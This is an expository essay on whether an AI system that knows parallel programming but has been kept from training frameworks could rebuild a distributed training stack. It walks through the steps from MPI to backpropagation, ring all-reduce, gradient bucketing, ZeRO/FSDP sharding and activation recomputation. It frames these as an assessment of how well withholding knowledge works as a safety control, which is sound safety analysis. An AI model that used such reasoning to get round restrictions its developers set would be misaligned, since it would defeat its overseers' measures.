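# From general parallel programming to a distributed training stack: how far the step is, and whether it can be withheld from an AI system

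## The question and the starting knowledge

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until its outputs fit a large set of examples. The largest networks have too many parameters for one processor to store, or to adjust in a reasonable time, so engineers spread the work over hundreds or thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, ran training steps for a model of a trillion parameters on 3,072 GPUs and kept the chips at 52% of their peak arithmetic rate. The software that does this is called a training stack. It includes everything from the calls that move data between processors to the routines that save a run to disk. A stack can divide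 the batch of examples, the stored training state, the individual matrix operations or the sequence of layers, and large runs usually combine several of these divisions.

Some proposals for safer AI call for restricted systems, which developers would build for one domain and from which they would withhold certain knowledge, including how to train further AI. They could do this by filtering the training data, making a finished model unlearn the knowledge, or blocking access to documents. One objection is that if an expert in parallel computing could reinvent distributed training in days, keeping training frameworks out of an AI system's data would delay the system by only a few days.

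The objection depends entirely on the "if", which people tend to judge by intuition. It helps to imagine an AI system that is fluent in MPI (the Message Passing Interface, a standard by which programs on separate processors exchange data), CUDA (NVIDIA's platform for programming its GPUs) and numerical methods, but knows nothing about PyTorch, Megatron-LM or any other training framework. We call this hypothetical system the parallel programmer and ask how far it is from a working training stack.

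### Inferential distance

The concept of inferential distance can make the word "far" more exact. LessWrong's wiki entry *Inferential Distance* defines it as the number of steps or concepts one person has to share with another before the point itself can get across. In the entry's example, the case for evolution is quick to make to a physicist who has never heard of the theory, because the physicist already has the concepts of evidence and naturalistic explanation. Someone with no scientific background needs those concepts first. In "Expecting Short Inferential Distances", a 2007 post on the same forum, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people systematically underestimate how much background their listeners lack.

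Yudkowsky's inferential distance lies between two people, one of whom already knows the answer and can choose the steps that lead the other to it. The parallel programmer has no one to do this. Its inferential distance is the amount of reasoning, experiment and outside help it needs to get from what it knows to a result it does not know, including the wrong turns that a listener is spared. Textbooks are a poor guide to this distance because they leave out the wrong turns. A three-line derivation may have taken a year to find, but a reader who has just followed it will tend to think anyone could have found it.

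The distance breaks down into three costs:

- **Reasoning steps** are deductions from what the parallel programmer already knows, such as working out which processor needs which numbers and when.
- **Experiments** settle what no deduction will settle, for instance whether a run stays stable at a given setting or how fast a particular network really is.
- **Engineering labour** is the writing, testing and repairing of code until the whole thing works on actual machines.

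Faster reasoning need not make the experiments faster. A system that reasons a thousand times faster than a person finishes the deductions in a thousandth of the time, but a test that needs 64 GPUs for a week still takes a week. So "in days" could be about right for the reasoning and badly wrong for the experiments. Outside help, such as a hint, a published setting or a library, reduces the work left to do.

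### Two versions of the question

In the porting version of the question, the parallel programmer is given a correct training program for one processor, the serial program, and has to get the same result on many GPUs. The serial program specifies the objective, the arithmetic and the rule for adjusting the parameters. It also provides a test, because on a small network the parallel code has to reproduce the serial code's numbers up to rounding. Scientific programmers start from much the same position when they port weather models and fluid solvers.

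In the from-scratch version, the parallel programmer has no serial program to start from and has never encountered a neural network. It must first think of fitting a very large parametrised function to examples, then find a procedure that fits it well. Only then does it need to work out how to use many processors.

The two versions of the objection to withholding are easy to confuse. Evidence that porting is quick does little to show that starting from scratch is quick too, and a restricted system might be in either position, depending on what its developers remove and what a user pastes into a prompt. How much the versions differ depends on what "numerical methods" covers, and settling that requires looking at what training computes.

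### One training step

Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (2016), in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*, set training out as a minimisation problem. There are n examples, each an input xᵢ with a desired output yᵢ. The network is a function h(x; w) with parameters w, and a loss function ℓ puts a number on the error of each output. Training looks for the w that makes the mean loss small:

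(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(h(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

A training program works towards this in steps, each on a small batch of the examples, and a step has three parts.

The forward pass runs the batch through the network. Layer k computes sₖ = fₖ(sₖ₋₁, wₖ) from the previous layer's result sₖ₋₁ and its own parameters wₖ. After the last layer, K, the program computes the loss L. The program keeps the intermediate results it will need again, which are called activations.

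The backward pass computes the gradient, which for every parameter is the rate at which the loss changes when that parameter changes. It starts from λ_K, the derivative of the loss with respect to the last layer's result, and works back through the layers:

λₖ₋₁ = (∂fₖ/∂sₖ₋₁)ᵀ λₖ  and  ∂L/∂wₖ = (∂fₖ/∂wₖ)ᵀ λₖ

Both derivatives depend on the values from the forward pass, hence the need to keep the activations.

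The update then moves each parameter a little against its gradient. A simple rule subtracts a small multiple of the gradient. Adam, a more elaborate and very widely used rule, keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and its square, and uses both to calculate the move. The optimizer state consists of the extra numbers, such as these averages, that an update rule carries from one step to the next.

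The backward pass, which machine learning calls backpropagation, is equally an engineering method. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) derives it from the adjoint state method. The layer equations are written as one system of constraints c(s, w) = 0, and the standard adjoint formula for the gradient of a quantity that depends on the solution then gives the recursion above. *Physics-enhanced reinforcement learning for real-time optimal control of dynamical systems* (2026) proves the matching result for a discrete-time control problem. Anyone who has used adjoints to calculate how a wing's drag responds to thousands of shape parameters has already solved a problem of this form.

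Automatic differentiation also reaches the same result mechanically. It breaks an ordinary numerical program into elementary operations and applies the chain rule to each. In reverse mode, it runs the program forward, then propagates derivatives from the output back to the inputs. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) describes backpropagation as a special case of reverse mode and lists uses of automatic differentiation in computational fluid dynamics, atmospheric science and engineering design. Reverse mode computes the whole gradient of a single output in one backward sweep, and the total computation is typically two to three times that of running the function. Forward mode needs a separate pass for every input, so only reverse mode is usable with billions of parameters. In the paper's benchmark, which used a thermodynamics formula with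 50 variables, the reverse-mode gradient took about twice as long as the formula itself and the finite-difference gradient about 29 times as long.

Reverse-mode automatic differentiation needs storage that, in the worst case, grows with the number of operations in the program. The automatic differentiation literature that Baydin and colleagues surveyed also included the standard remedy, which is to store some intermediate values and recompute the rest. A filter that removed every text on neural networks but kept those on aerodynamics would therefore leave in both the backward pass and the usual method for reducing its memory use.

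The other ingredient is the stochastic gradient method, in which each step uses a noisy gradient from a few examples instead of the exact gradient from all of them. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), Robbins and Monro invented it to solve systems of equations in random variables, so a parallel programmer could learn it, too, without any mention of neural networks. But a well-schooled numerical analyst who knows the method might still start with conventional gradient-based optimisation, which Bottou and his co-authors write typically falters in large-scale machine learning. The training problem for deep networks is also nonconvex, and nobody can expect to solve it to global optimality, so the analyst might decide on sound theoretical grounds that it is not worth attempting. People learned by trying that approximate solutions are good enough.

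The history supports both sides. Control theorists understood the essence of reverse mode in the early 1960s. Linnainmaa published a description in 1970, Werbos put the method in more formal terms in 1974, Parker reinvented it for machine learning in 1985, and Rumelhart's group made it famous in 1986, learning of Parker's work only after their own discovery. Baydin and colleagues describe two research communities that stayed separate despite being closely related. So many independent discoveries suggest that the step is short for anyone who attempts it. But about a quarter of a century passed between the control theorists and Rumelhart, and *Patterns, predictions, and actions* dates stochastic gradient descent's becoming the default in machine learning only to the early 2000s. The mathematics was available for most of that time, but researchers lacked a good reason to put it together and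 computers fast enough to make the effort worthwhile.

The difficulty of the from-scratch version depends most on whether the AI system knows stochastic gradient methods, adjoint methods and reverse-mode automatic differentiation. If it does, it has nearly every part of a training step and lacks mainly the network design and a reason to believe that the whole will work. Otherwise, it also has to invent the backward pass. This knowledge matters little in the porting version, because the serial program already contains the training step.

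### What MPI already supplies

Processors that share a training step have to exchange data, nearly always in patterns that MPI programmers use daily. The early MPI standard, hosted on Netlib, defines collective communication as communication that involves a group of processes, all of which call the same routine. *Collective Communication* (Chan, Heimlich and colleagues, 2006) presents the common collective operations side by side and derives lower bounds on the time they take. In the table, p is the number of processes, n the length of the full array and β the time to transfer one item.

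| Operation | Before | After | Least transfer time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast | One process has an array | Every process has it | nβ |
| All-reduce | Every process has its own array | Every process has the sum of all the arrays | 2·((p−1)/p)·nβ |
| Reduce-scatter | Every process has its own array | Each process has one piece of the sum | ((p−1)/p)·nβ |
| All-gather | Each process has one piece of an array | Every process has all the pieces | ((p−1)/p)·nβ |

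An example with two processes shows how the last three operations are related. One process holds (1, 2) and the other holds (10, 20). After an all-reduce, both hold (11, 22). After a reduce-scatter instead, the first holds 11 and the second holds 22, and if an all-gather follows, both hold (11, 22). An all-reduce is therefore a reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather, and its transfer time in the table is the sum of theirs.

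All of this is familiar to parallel programmers, so the distance for this part is close to zero. Thakur, Rabenseifner and Gropp, in *Optimization of Collective Communication Operations in MPICH*, cite a five-year study of production programs on a Cray supercomputer in Stuttgart, in which all-reduce and reduce (where only one process receives the sum) took more than 40% of the time spent in MPI. The current MPI standard still defines the same reductions in its chapter *Global Reduction Operations* (MPI Forum, 2025). NVIDIA's communication library for GPUs, NCCL, offers them under nearly the same names, and *Demystifying NCCL* (2025) traces its ring algorithms for all-reduce, all-gather and reduce-scatter step by step. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) calculates communication costs for training with the same factors of (p−1)/p that Chan and colleagues gave for general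 clusters twenty years earlier.

To predict how long an exchange takes, the parallel programmer has a simple model. A message of n bytes costs

α + nβ

where α is the latency, a fixed start-up time per message, and β is the transfer time per byte, the inverse of the bandwidth. Take a latency of 10 microseconds and a bandwidth of 25 gigabytes per second, round figures for illustration. A message of one kilobyte then costs almost nothing beyond the latency. One gigabyte takes 40 milliseconds, and the latency vanishes in it. The two terms are equal at 250 kilobytes. Small messages are worth merging and large ones are worth shrinking.

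AI clusters complicate the model a little because each machine holds several GPUs. *Breadth-First Pipeline Parallelism* (2022) describes the usual arrangement, in which a fast NVLink network connects the GPUs within a machine and a slower InfiniBand network connects the machines. *Understanding and Improving Communication Performance in Multi-node LLM Inference* (2025) accounts for this by using one latency and bandwidth for links inside a machine and another for links between machines. A programmer who has worked on clusters of multiprocessor machines has already seen this two-level layout.

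Thakur and colleagues also provide a small example, from outside neural networks, of all three problems that inferential distance causes. They compared two ways to perform an all-gather. In the ring, each process passes data to its neighbour until every process has all the data, which takes p−1 rounds and a time of (p−1)α + ((p−1)/p)·nβ. In recursive doubling, processes exchange all the data they hold with partners at distance 1, then 2, then 4, and so on. This moves the same amount of data in log₂(p) rounds, so 64 processes incur 6 latencies instead of 63. By the formulas, recursive doubling is never slower.

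On two real clusters of 64 nodes each, the ring was faster for long messages. The researchers suspected that communication between neighbours was more efficient, so they benchmarked about 48 communication patterns and found that some reached more than twice the bandwidth of others. They then used measurements to choose the message size at which to switch algorithms, which was 512 kilobytes when the number of processes was a power of two. Recursive doubling also proved "tricky to get right" for other numbers of processes, but this took labour rather than insight. So experts working with pencil and paper derived correct formulas for both algorithms but chose the wrong one for long messages. Measuring took little effort, and the mistake would have reduced speed without making any result wrong.

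### A model that fits on no single GPU

The example used to compare the layouts is a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with 48 layers and a width of 4,096. The width is the length of the vector that represents each token (a word or part of a word) as it passes through the layers. *Breadth-First Pipeline Parallelism* puts the parameter count of such a model at about 12 × layers × width². The 12 comes from the matrices in each layer. The part that relates tokens to one another has four matrices of size width × width, and the part that processes tokens separately has two, each four times as large. This model therefore has 12 × 48 × 4,096², or about 9.7 billion, parameters. The hardware is 64 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, in 8 machines of 8.

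Each parameter takes two bytes in a 16-bit format, so the parameters come to 19 gigabytes and fit easily. Training needs far more memory. In *ZeRO*, Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019) counted the memory for training with Adam in mixed precision, where the forward and backward passes use fast 16-bit arithmetic and the update uses 32-bit numbers. Any numerical analyst would recognise why training keeps a 32-bit copy of the parameters. A 16-bit number carries about three decimal digits, so a small enough change to a parameter would be lost to rounding.

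| Array | Bytes per parameter | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, 16-bit | 2 | 19.3 GB |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 19.3 GB |
| Parameters, 32-bit copy | 4 | 38.7 GB |
| Adam's average of the gradients | 4 | 38.7 GB |
| Adam's average of their squares | 4 | 38.7 GB |
| Total | 16 | about 155 GB |

Rajbhandari and colleagues count the last three arrays as optimizer state. At 12 bytes per parameter, it takes up 116 gigabytes, more than an 80-gigabyte GPU can hold. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* adopts the total of 16 bytes per parameter as a convention, and *Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning* (2025) arrives at the same total for either of the two common 16-bit formats. The total is still a convention, since a program that kept its gradients in 32 bits would need 18 bytes. In the porting version, the parallel programmer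 can work out the figure by listing the serial program's arrays and their types. Starting from scratch, it would first have to find out that 16-bit arithmetic is good enough for most of the work.

Activations need additional memory. Rajbhandari and colleagues put this at about 60 gigabytes for GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on a batch of 32 sequences of roughly a thousand tokens each. Recomputing most of the activations during the backward pass cuts this to about 8 gigabytes but requires a third more computation. GPT-2 has 48 layers, like the running example, but is narrower, with a width of 1,600. Activation memory grows in proportion to width, so the running example would need roughly 150 gigabytes for the same batch without recomputation and 20 with it.

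The serial program is correct but cannot run at this size on any one of the 64 GPUs, so the parallel programmer can check its work against the serial program on a single GPU only for smaller networks. The cluster has 5,120 gigabytes of memory in total, about 33 times the 155 gigabytes that the parameters, gradients and optimizer state require, so they fit easily as long as no GPU has to hold them all.

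## Data parallelism and sharded training state

The batch is the easiest thing to divide among the 64 GPUs. Dividing it speeds up each training step, but every GPU still holds all 155 gigabytes of training state. Dividing the batch is still the place to start, because the communication it requires also provides a way to solve the memory problem.

### Splitting the batch

For a batch of B examples, the gradient of the mean loss is the mean of the gradients for the separate examples:

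∇L = (1/B) Σᵢ ∇ℓᵢ

No term of the gradient sum depends on another, so p GPUs can each hold a complete copy of the model, run the forward and backward passes on their own share of the batch, and add up their gradients with one all-reduce. Every GPU then applies the same update to the same parameters. This is data parallelism, and it follows from the serial program by deduction alone. Monte Carlo codes divide their samples in the same way.

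Data parallelism needs little besides gradient averaging. According to PyTorch's *Distributed Data Parallel* (2026), a design note based on an early version of the framework's implementation, one process broadcasts its initial parameters to the others. The copies therefore start equal, and they stay equal because they receive the same averaged gradient at every step. The update code runs as if there were only one processor.

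The derivation assumes that the network computes each example's loss from that example alone. Batch normalisation, a layer common in image networks, rescales each example by the mean and variance of the whole batch, so splitting the batch changes what the network computes. Transformers do not normally use it. The parallel programmer could tell from the serial program whether this assumption holds, if it thought to check.

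Averaging the mean gradients from each GPU can give the wrong result when the GPUs process different numbers of examples. Suppose one GPU receives three examples with gradients 1, 2 and 3, and another receives a single example with gradient 10. The local means are 2 and 10, and their mean is 6, but the mean over all four examples is 4. Giving every GPU the same number of examples does not always fix this, because language models usually average the loss over tokens, and sequences can differ in length. The solution is to add the gradient sums from all GPUs and divide once by the total count. PyTorch's standard all-reduce takes the mean across processes, which is correct only when every process has the same count. Its sharded version lets the user set another divisor.

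Forgetting to divide at all makes the gradient 64 times too large. With the simple update rule, the run would probably diverge within a few steps. With Adam, the loss would fall much as it should, because Adam divides the running average of the gradient by the square root of the running average of its square, and a constant factor cancels almost completely. The error would show only where something else depended on the size of the gradient, such as a cap on its norm. To catch it, the programmer has to compare gradients, not just loss curves, with those of the serial program.

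The order of the sum and the division matters too. The largest number in the older of the two common 16-bit formats is 65,504, so a sum over 64 GPUs can overflow. Dividing every term by 64 beforehand can round small gradients to zero. *TORCHTITAN* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a PyTorch training system, mentions an older compromise of dividing by the square root of the number of GPUs both before and after the sum. The system itself adds the gradients in 32 bits and divides once. A numerical analyst could work out either solution by thinking about the formats.

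### Ring all-reduce

The gradients of the running example take up 19.3 gigabytes. *The Life of a Token* (2026) describes the most naive all-reduce, in which every GPU sends its whole array to every other. Each of the 64 GPUs would then send about 1,218 gigabytes per step. At 50 gigabytes per second, a round figure for a fast link between machines, that would take over 24 seconds. Summing the gradients on one GPU and broadcasting the result would reduce the overall traffic, but that one GPU would still receive 1,218 gigabytes.

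A ring spreads the work evenly. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) describes an example with three GPUs, each of which splits its gradients into pieces a, b and c. In the table, a₀ is GPU 0's version of piece a, and A, B and C are the finished totals.

| Round | GPU 0 sends to GPU 1 | GPU 1 sends to GPU 2 | GPU 2 sends to GPU 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
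| 1 | a₀ | b₁ | c₂ |
| 2 | c₀ + c₂ | a₀ + a₁ | b₁ + b₂ |
| 3 | B | C | A |
| 4 | A | B | C |

In rounds 1 and 2, each GPU adds what it receives to its own version of the piece. After round 2, GPU 0 has the total for B, GPU 1 for C and GPU 2 for A, which completes a reduce-scatter. Rounds 3 and 4 are an all-gather, in which the GPUs only pass on finished totals.

With p GPUs there are p pieces and 2(p−1) rounds, and each GPU sends one piece per round. It therefore sends

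2(p−1)/p

times the size of the array. For 64 GPUs this is 1.97 × 19.3, or about 38 gigabytes, which takes 0.76 seconds at 50 gigabytes per second. The 126 latencies of 10 microseconds add just over a thousandth of a second. The traffic per GPU hardly depends on the number of GPUs: it is 34 gigabytes for 8 of them and never exceeds 39.

Patarasuk and Yuan, in *Bandwidth Optimal All-reduce Algorithms for Clusters of Workstations*, proved that no algorithm can do better on this count. They considered the all-reduce of a single number and showed that each process added to the group requires at least two more messages, so N processes need at least 2(N−1) messages, or 2(N−1)/N per process if spread evenly. Their paper is about general clusters and is a good indication of how short the step to distributed training was. It describes the algorithm as a combination of "three existing ideas": splitting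 an all-reduce into a reduce-scatter and an all-gather, running both around a ring, and laying out the ring so that no two messages need the same link at once. The parallel programmer could repeat this derivation but doesn't need to, because it can call the all-reduce in MPI or NCCL.

As with the all-gather, choosing between the ring and its alternatives requires measurement. *SpCCL* (2026), which presents a communication library for sparse data, timed a ring against a tree on arrays of 50 and 512 mebibytes. The ring was faster at both sizes, even though the tree needs far fewer rounds.

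A ring also adds numbers in a different order from the serial program, and the order varies from piece to piece, so rounding makes the results slightly different. Patarasuk and Yuan list this as a possible problem. The copies of the model don't diverge as a result, because the ring completes each total once and then copies it. But a test against the serial program has to allow a tolerance, and it takes some experience to choose one loose enough for rounding and tight enough to catch mistakes.

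### Buckets and overlap

Whether 0.76 seconds is a lot depends on how long the computation takes. The cost model in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) comes to about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token for a forward and backward pass. If each GPU processes 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens at 400 trillion operations per second (again a round figure), the computation takes about 4.8 seconds, and an all-reduce at the end lengthens the step by 16%. With a single sequence per GPU, the computation takes 0.15 seconds and the all-reduce takes five times as long. Bigger batches therefore reduce the share of each step spent on communication, but it takes experiments to find out whether the model still trains well on them.

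Most of the waiting is avoidable. The backward pass starts at the last layer, whose gradients are final while the GPU still has 47 layers to process, so their all-reduce can start immediately. MPI programmers do the same when they exchange the borders of a simulation grid while computing its interior.

Starting a separate all-reduce for every small array would incur the latencies each time, so frameworks group gradients into buckets. PyTorch's buckets hold about 25 megabytes, according to *MCCL* (2026), which is about training on a network of Macs. PyTorch assigns parameters to buckets in roughly the reverse of their order in the model, since gradients should become ready in that order. Each parameter has a hook, a small function that runs when the parameter's gradient is ready, and the last hook to run in a bucket triggers the all-reduce. *ZEMA* (2026) applies the same scheme to the statistics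 that its own training method exchanges, which saved 59 milliseconds per step without changing the result.

The parallel programmer could deduce the scheme but would have to try several bucket sizes to find the best one, partly because real latencies differ between links and algorithms. At 10 microseconds per message, a ring of 64 GPUs spends 1.3 milliseconds on latency for each bucket and only about 1 millisecond on moving 25 megabytes. The gradients of the running example fill about 770 such buckets, so latency raises the total communication time from 0.76 to 1.7 seconds. Buckets ten times as large would reduce it to about 0.86 seconds. Either total could overlap fully with a backward pass of 3.2 seconds, but with a quarter of the batch the pass would be too short for either. Very large buckets delay communication, and one that holds all the gradients cannot be sent until the backward pass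 is over.

A programmer who concluded that a single huge message was best might first copy all the gradients into one 32-bit array, which would take another 38.7 gigabytes in the running example. Rajbhandari and colleagues noted this problem in high-performance libraries of the time, which fused all the parameters into one buffer that took 12 gigabytes for a model with 3 billion parameters. Their solution was a buffer of constant size, just large enough for efficient communication.

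When all-reduces are launched during the backward pass, GPUs can also run into a problem familiar to MPI programmers, mismatched collective operations. Two GPUs may complete their buckets in different orders, and if each launches a bucket as soon as it is ready, the program either hangs or adds up the wrong numbers. PyTorch prevents this by always launching buckets in the same order, even if a later one is ready first. *ZEMA* adds that the bucket boundaries must be identical on every GPU.

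Training can hang for another reason when some examples skip some layers of the network. The skipped parameters never get a gradient, so their bucket never fills and the other GPUs wait for it forever. PyTorch has an option that, after each forward pass, traces which parameters contributed to the output and marks the rest as ready. The parallel programmer needs to know something about the network to handle this problem, but could soon work out where to look from a hung run.

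Performance bugs are harder to notice. PyTorch later added a compiler that can turn the whole backward pass into a single unit. No hook runs until that unit has finished, so every all-reduce starts at the end and communication no longer overlaps with computation. PyTorch's developers responded by splitting the compiled program at the bucket boundaries. Without these splits, the run is slower but its results are still correct, so a developer has to profile it to find the cause.

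### One owner for each piece of state

After the reduce-scatter, which is the first half of an all-reduce, each GPU has the total for one 64th of the gradient. Adam updates each parameter using only that parameter's gradient and running averages, so each GPU can immediately update the matching 64th of the parameters. The all-gather then distributes updated parameters instead of gradients. It moves the same amount of data, and every GPU ends the step with the same updated model as in ordinary data parallelism.

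With this arrangement, each GPU needs Adam's averages and the 32-bit parameters for only one of the 64 pieces. Plain data parallelism instead keeps 64 identical copies of all these numbers. Anyone who has divided a simulation grid among processes knows the alternative of assigning each piece of data to one process.

ZeRO (Rajbhandari et al.) applies this idea in three stages. Stage 1 divides the optimizer state as just described. In stage 2, the GPUs also sum each gradient on the GPU that owns it during the backward pass, then delete it from the others. Stage 3 also divides the 16-bit parameters. Each GPU gathers a layer's parameters just before using the layer and afterwards deletes those it doesn't own, in both the forward and backward passes. PyTorch calls its version of stage 3 fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP). The table gives the resource requirements for P parameters on N GPUs.

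| What the GPUs divide | Memory per GPU in bytes | Running example | Elements sent per GPU and step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16P | 155 GB | 2P |
| Optimizer state (stage 1) | 4P + 12P/N | 40.5 GB | 2P |
| Optimizer state and gradients (stage 2) | 2P + 14P/N | 21.4 GB | 2P |
| All training state (stage 3) | 16P/N | 2.4 GB | 3P |

The traffic column leaves out the factor (N−1)/N, which is close to 1. Its last entry is the sum of P elements gathered in the forward pass, P gathered in the backward pass and P for the reduce-scatter of the gradients. In the running example, stage 3 raises the traffic per GPU from 38 to 57 gigabytes. Traffic is higher still in current practice. Liang and colleagues gather parameters in 16 bits but add gradients in 32 bits, which raises the traffic to 76 gigabytes, or 1.5 seconds at 50 gigabytes per second.

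Every row of the table can be deduced from the serial program and the definitions of the collective operations. But data parallelism was already in wide use before Rajbhandari and colleagues published the arrangement in 2019, so the idea is evidently harder to think of than to understand.

The formulas agree well with measurements of the memory that training state uses. Liang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta language model with 8 billion parameters, with all training state divided among the GPUs. Each GPU used 81.9 gibibytes in a run on 8 GPUs and 67.0 in a run on 128. (A gibibyte is about 7% more than a gigabyte.) The measured difference is 14.9 gibibytes, close to the 14.0 that the formula 16P/N predicts. But on 128 GPUs, the formula accounts for only about 1 of the 67 gibibytes. Activations, temporary buffers and unusable gaps in memory make up the rest. Rajbhandari and colleagues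 also found that less fits in memory than the formula predicts. On 64 GPUs of 32 gigabytes each, stage 1 could fit a model with 7.6 billion parameters by the formula, but the largest they could run had 6.2 billion.

Doubling the number of processors normally gives somewhat less than twice the speed. When Rajbhandari and colleagues divided the state of a 60-billion-parameter model across 64 to 400 GPUs, throughput more than doubled each time they doubled the number of GPUs. Each GPU had less state to store, so it could process more examples at a time, which uses the hardware more efficiently. Liang and colleagues kept the number of examples per GPU constant and saw the usual pattern, with throughput per GPU about 10% lower on 128 GPUs than on 8.

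A first implementation can fail in new ways. For example, many training programs cap the norm of the gradient before the update. If each GPU calculates the norm from only its own piece of the gradient, the GPUs get different norms and scale their parts of the update inconsistently. They have to add up their sums of squares across GPUs first. Skipping this step would not crash the run, but a comparison with the serial program would reveal the error.

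Unequal pieces also cause trouble. To divide n bytes among N processes, Patarasuk and Yuan gave every process except the last n/N bytes, rounded up, and gave the last process the remainder. This works for the large arrays they had in mind, but with 100 bytes and 64 processes, the first 63 processes get two bytes each and the last gets −26. According to PyTorch's documentation, *torch.distributed.fsdp.fully_shard* (2024, last updated April 2026), the software cuts each parameter array along its first dimension by default. With 100 rows and 64 GPUs, 50 GPUs get two rows each and the other 14 get none. Users can choose another dimension, but only if the number of GPUs divides its size exactly.

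PyTorch's first version of FSDP avoided most of these imbalances by joining a group of arrays into one long vector and cutting it into equal pieces. This worked, but made it hard to tell which process held which numbers, and harder still to combine sharding with other ways of dividing a model. The current version therefore divides each array separately. The parallel programmer might well arrive at the first design by reasoning, but would probably discover its weakness only when trying to extend it.

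### Gathering parameters without a memory spike

The 2.4 gigabytes for stage 3 exclude the parameters that a GPU is currently using, so Besta and colleagues give their version of the formula only "up to transient all-gather buffers". These buffers can undo the entire saving. The most literal implementation gathers the whole model at the start of the step and sums the gradients at the end. Its memory use peaks at 41 gigabytes, made up of 19.3 gigabytes of gathered parameters, 19.3 gigabytes of gradients and the original 2.4. That is slightly more than stage 1 needs, with no less communication.

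PyTorch users get the same behaviour if they shard the model as one unit, which the documentation calls "almost never what you want". It recommends one unit per layer, with a final unit for the remaining parameters. Each layer in the running example has 201 million parameters, which take up 0.4 gigabytes in 16 bits. A GPU that holds the current layer, the next one and one layer's gradients needs 1.2 gigabytes on top of its permanent share, so the peak is about 3.6 gigabytes.

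The program also has to delete each gathered layer after using it. If it doesn't do so in the forward pass, the layers accumulate until the GPU holds all 19.3 gigabytes again. Keeping the parameters can be worthwhile when there is memory to spare, because it avoids the second gather and reduces the traffic from 3P to 2P. PyTorch has a setting for this. Liang and colleagues keep only the final layer, since the backward pass needs it immediately.

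Gathering layer by layer lets the GPU fetch one layer while it computes another. PyTorch puts communication and computation on separate CUDA streams, which are queues of GPU work that can run side by side. The CPU fills these queues faster than the GPU empties them, so a program can request too many layers in advance and run out of memory. The first version of FSDP had an option to prevent this by making the CPU wait. The current version manages the buffers differently, so the CPU doesn't have to wait. Liang and colleagues report that it used 7% less memory on average than the first version on Llama 2 7B.

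Some of these trade-offs have no general answer. By default, PyTorch allows one buffer for outgoing gradients at a time, so on a slow network the backward pass has to stop until the buffer is free. An experimental setting allows more buffers but uses more memory. A CUDA expert would understand this trade-off immediately but would have to profile a run to decide how to set it.

At larger scales, latency becomes the main problem. In the running example, gathering one layer on 64 GPUs takes about 8.6 milliseconds by the simple cost model, including 0.6 milliseconds of latency. The forward computation for that layer takes about 33 milliseconds, so the gather stays hidden. With the same ring on 4,096 GPUs, latency alone is 41 milliseconds, and the computation has to wait. *The Big Send-off* (2025) points out that latency grows linearly with the number of GPUs for ring algorithms in general, and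 Liang and colleagues observe this in FSDP. They consider sharding alone often sufficient up to about 512 GPUs.

MPI programmers have long had recursive doubling as an alternative to the ring algorithm. According to *PAT* (2025), NCCL then offered only the ring for all-gather and reduce-scatter, and the paper presents a logarithmic algorithm to fill the gap. In this case, a parallel programmer who knew the MPI literature would have known a technique that the standard GPU library lacked.

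Another remedy is to shard the state within small groups, so that each group holds one full copy, which Liang and colleagues call hybrid sharding. If the 8 GPUs in each machine of the running example form a group, each GPU stores 19.3 gigabytes, and the gathers run over the fast links inside the machine. The only traffic between machines is an all-reduce of each GPU's eighth of the gradients, about 4.2 gigabytes per GPU. The scheme follows directly from the cluster's two-level layout, but whether it is worth the extra memory depends on measured bandwidths.

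### Recomputing activations

Sharding reduces the memory for training state but not for activations, which would take up about 150 gigabytes on each GPU for a batch of 32 sequences. Recomputation reduces activation memory. In the simplest version, the program stores only the input to each layer and discards the activations computed inside it. When the backward pass reaches the layer, the program recomputes those activations from the stored input, uses them and discards them again.

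Rajbhandari and colleagues estimate that a GPT-2-like network stores about 12 × width values per token in each layer, while the layer's input has only 1 × width. In the running example, a layer's input takes up 0.27 gigabytes for the whole batch. All 48 inputs come to 12.9 gigabytes, and the activations of the one layer being recomputed add 3.2, for a total of 16.1.

Recomputing activations adds one forward pass to each training step. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, because it computes two products for each matrix, one for the gradient with respect to the layer's input and one for the gradient with respect to its parameters. The extra pass therefore raises the computation per step from about three forward passes' worth to four, the one-third increase that Rajbhandari and colleagues cite.

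Storing the input to every layer is not quite optimal. If the program stores only every k-th input, it has fewer inputs to keep but has to recompute k layers at once. Measured in layer inputs, the memory is

48/k + 12k

which is 60 for k = 1, 48 for k = 2 and 52 for k = 3. Storing every second input brings the total down to 12.9 gigabytes at no extra computation. For a chain of n steps whose insides need no more memory than their inputs, the corresponding sum n/k + k is smallest when k is the square root of n.

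Specialists in automatic differentiation call this technique checkpointing. Andreas Griewank showed in 1992 that applying it recursively can make both memory and repeated work grow only logarithmically with the length of the computation. In 2000, Griewank and Andrea Walther published an algorithm that finds the best placement for a given number of checkpoints. Such schedules matter for simulations with many thousands of time steps. The single-level version is enough for a network with only 48 layers, so a parallel programmer trained on adjoint methods would know more about checkpointing than the task requires.

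It would know less about the inside of a layer, where some operations take a lot of computation to repeat and others produce results that take a lot of memory to store. The system that Liang and colleagues describe has a selective mode, which keeps the results of compute-heavy operations such as matrix multiplications and recomputes the lighter ones. An operation count suggests this policy. But to balance memory against speed, the system saves the results of only every other matrix multiplication, a setting nobody would deduce without trying the alternatives.

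Recomputation also has to reproduce the first forward pass exactly. Some networks use dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training. If the second pass draws new random numbers, the backward pass uses activations that never contributed to the loss, and the gradient is wrong without any error message. Programmers of stochastic simulations will recognise the problem and save the state of the random number generator.

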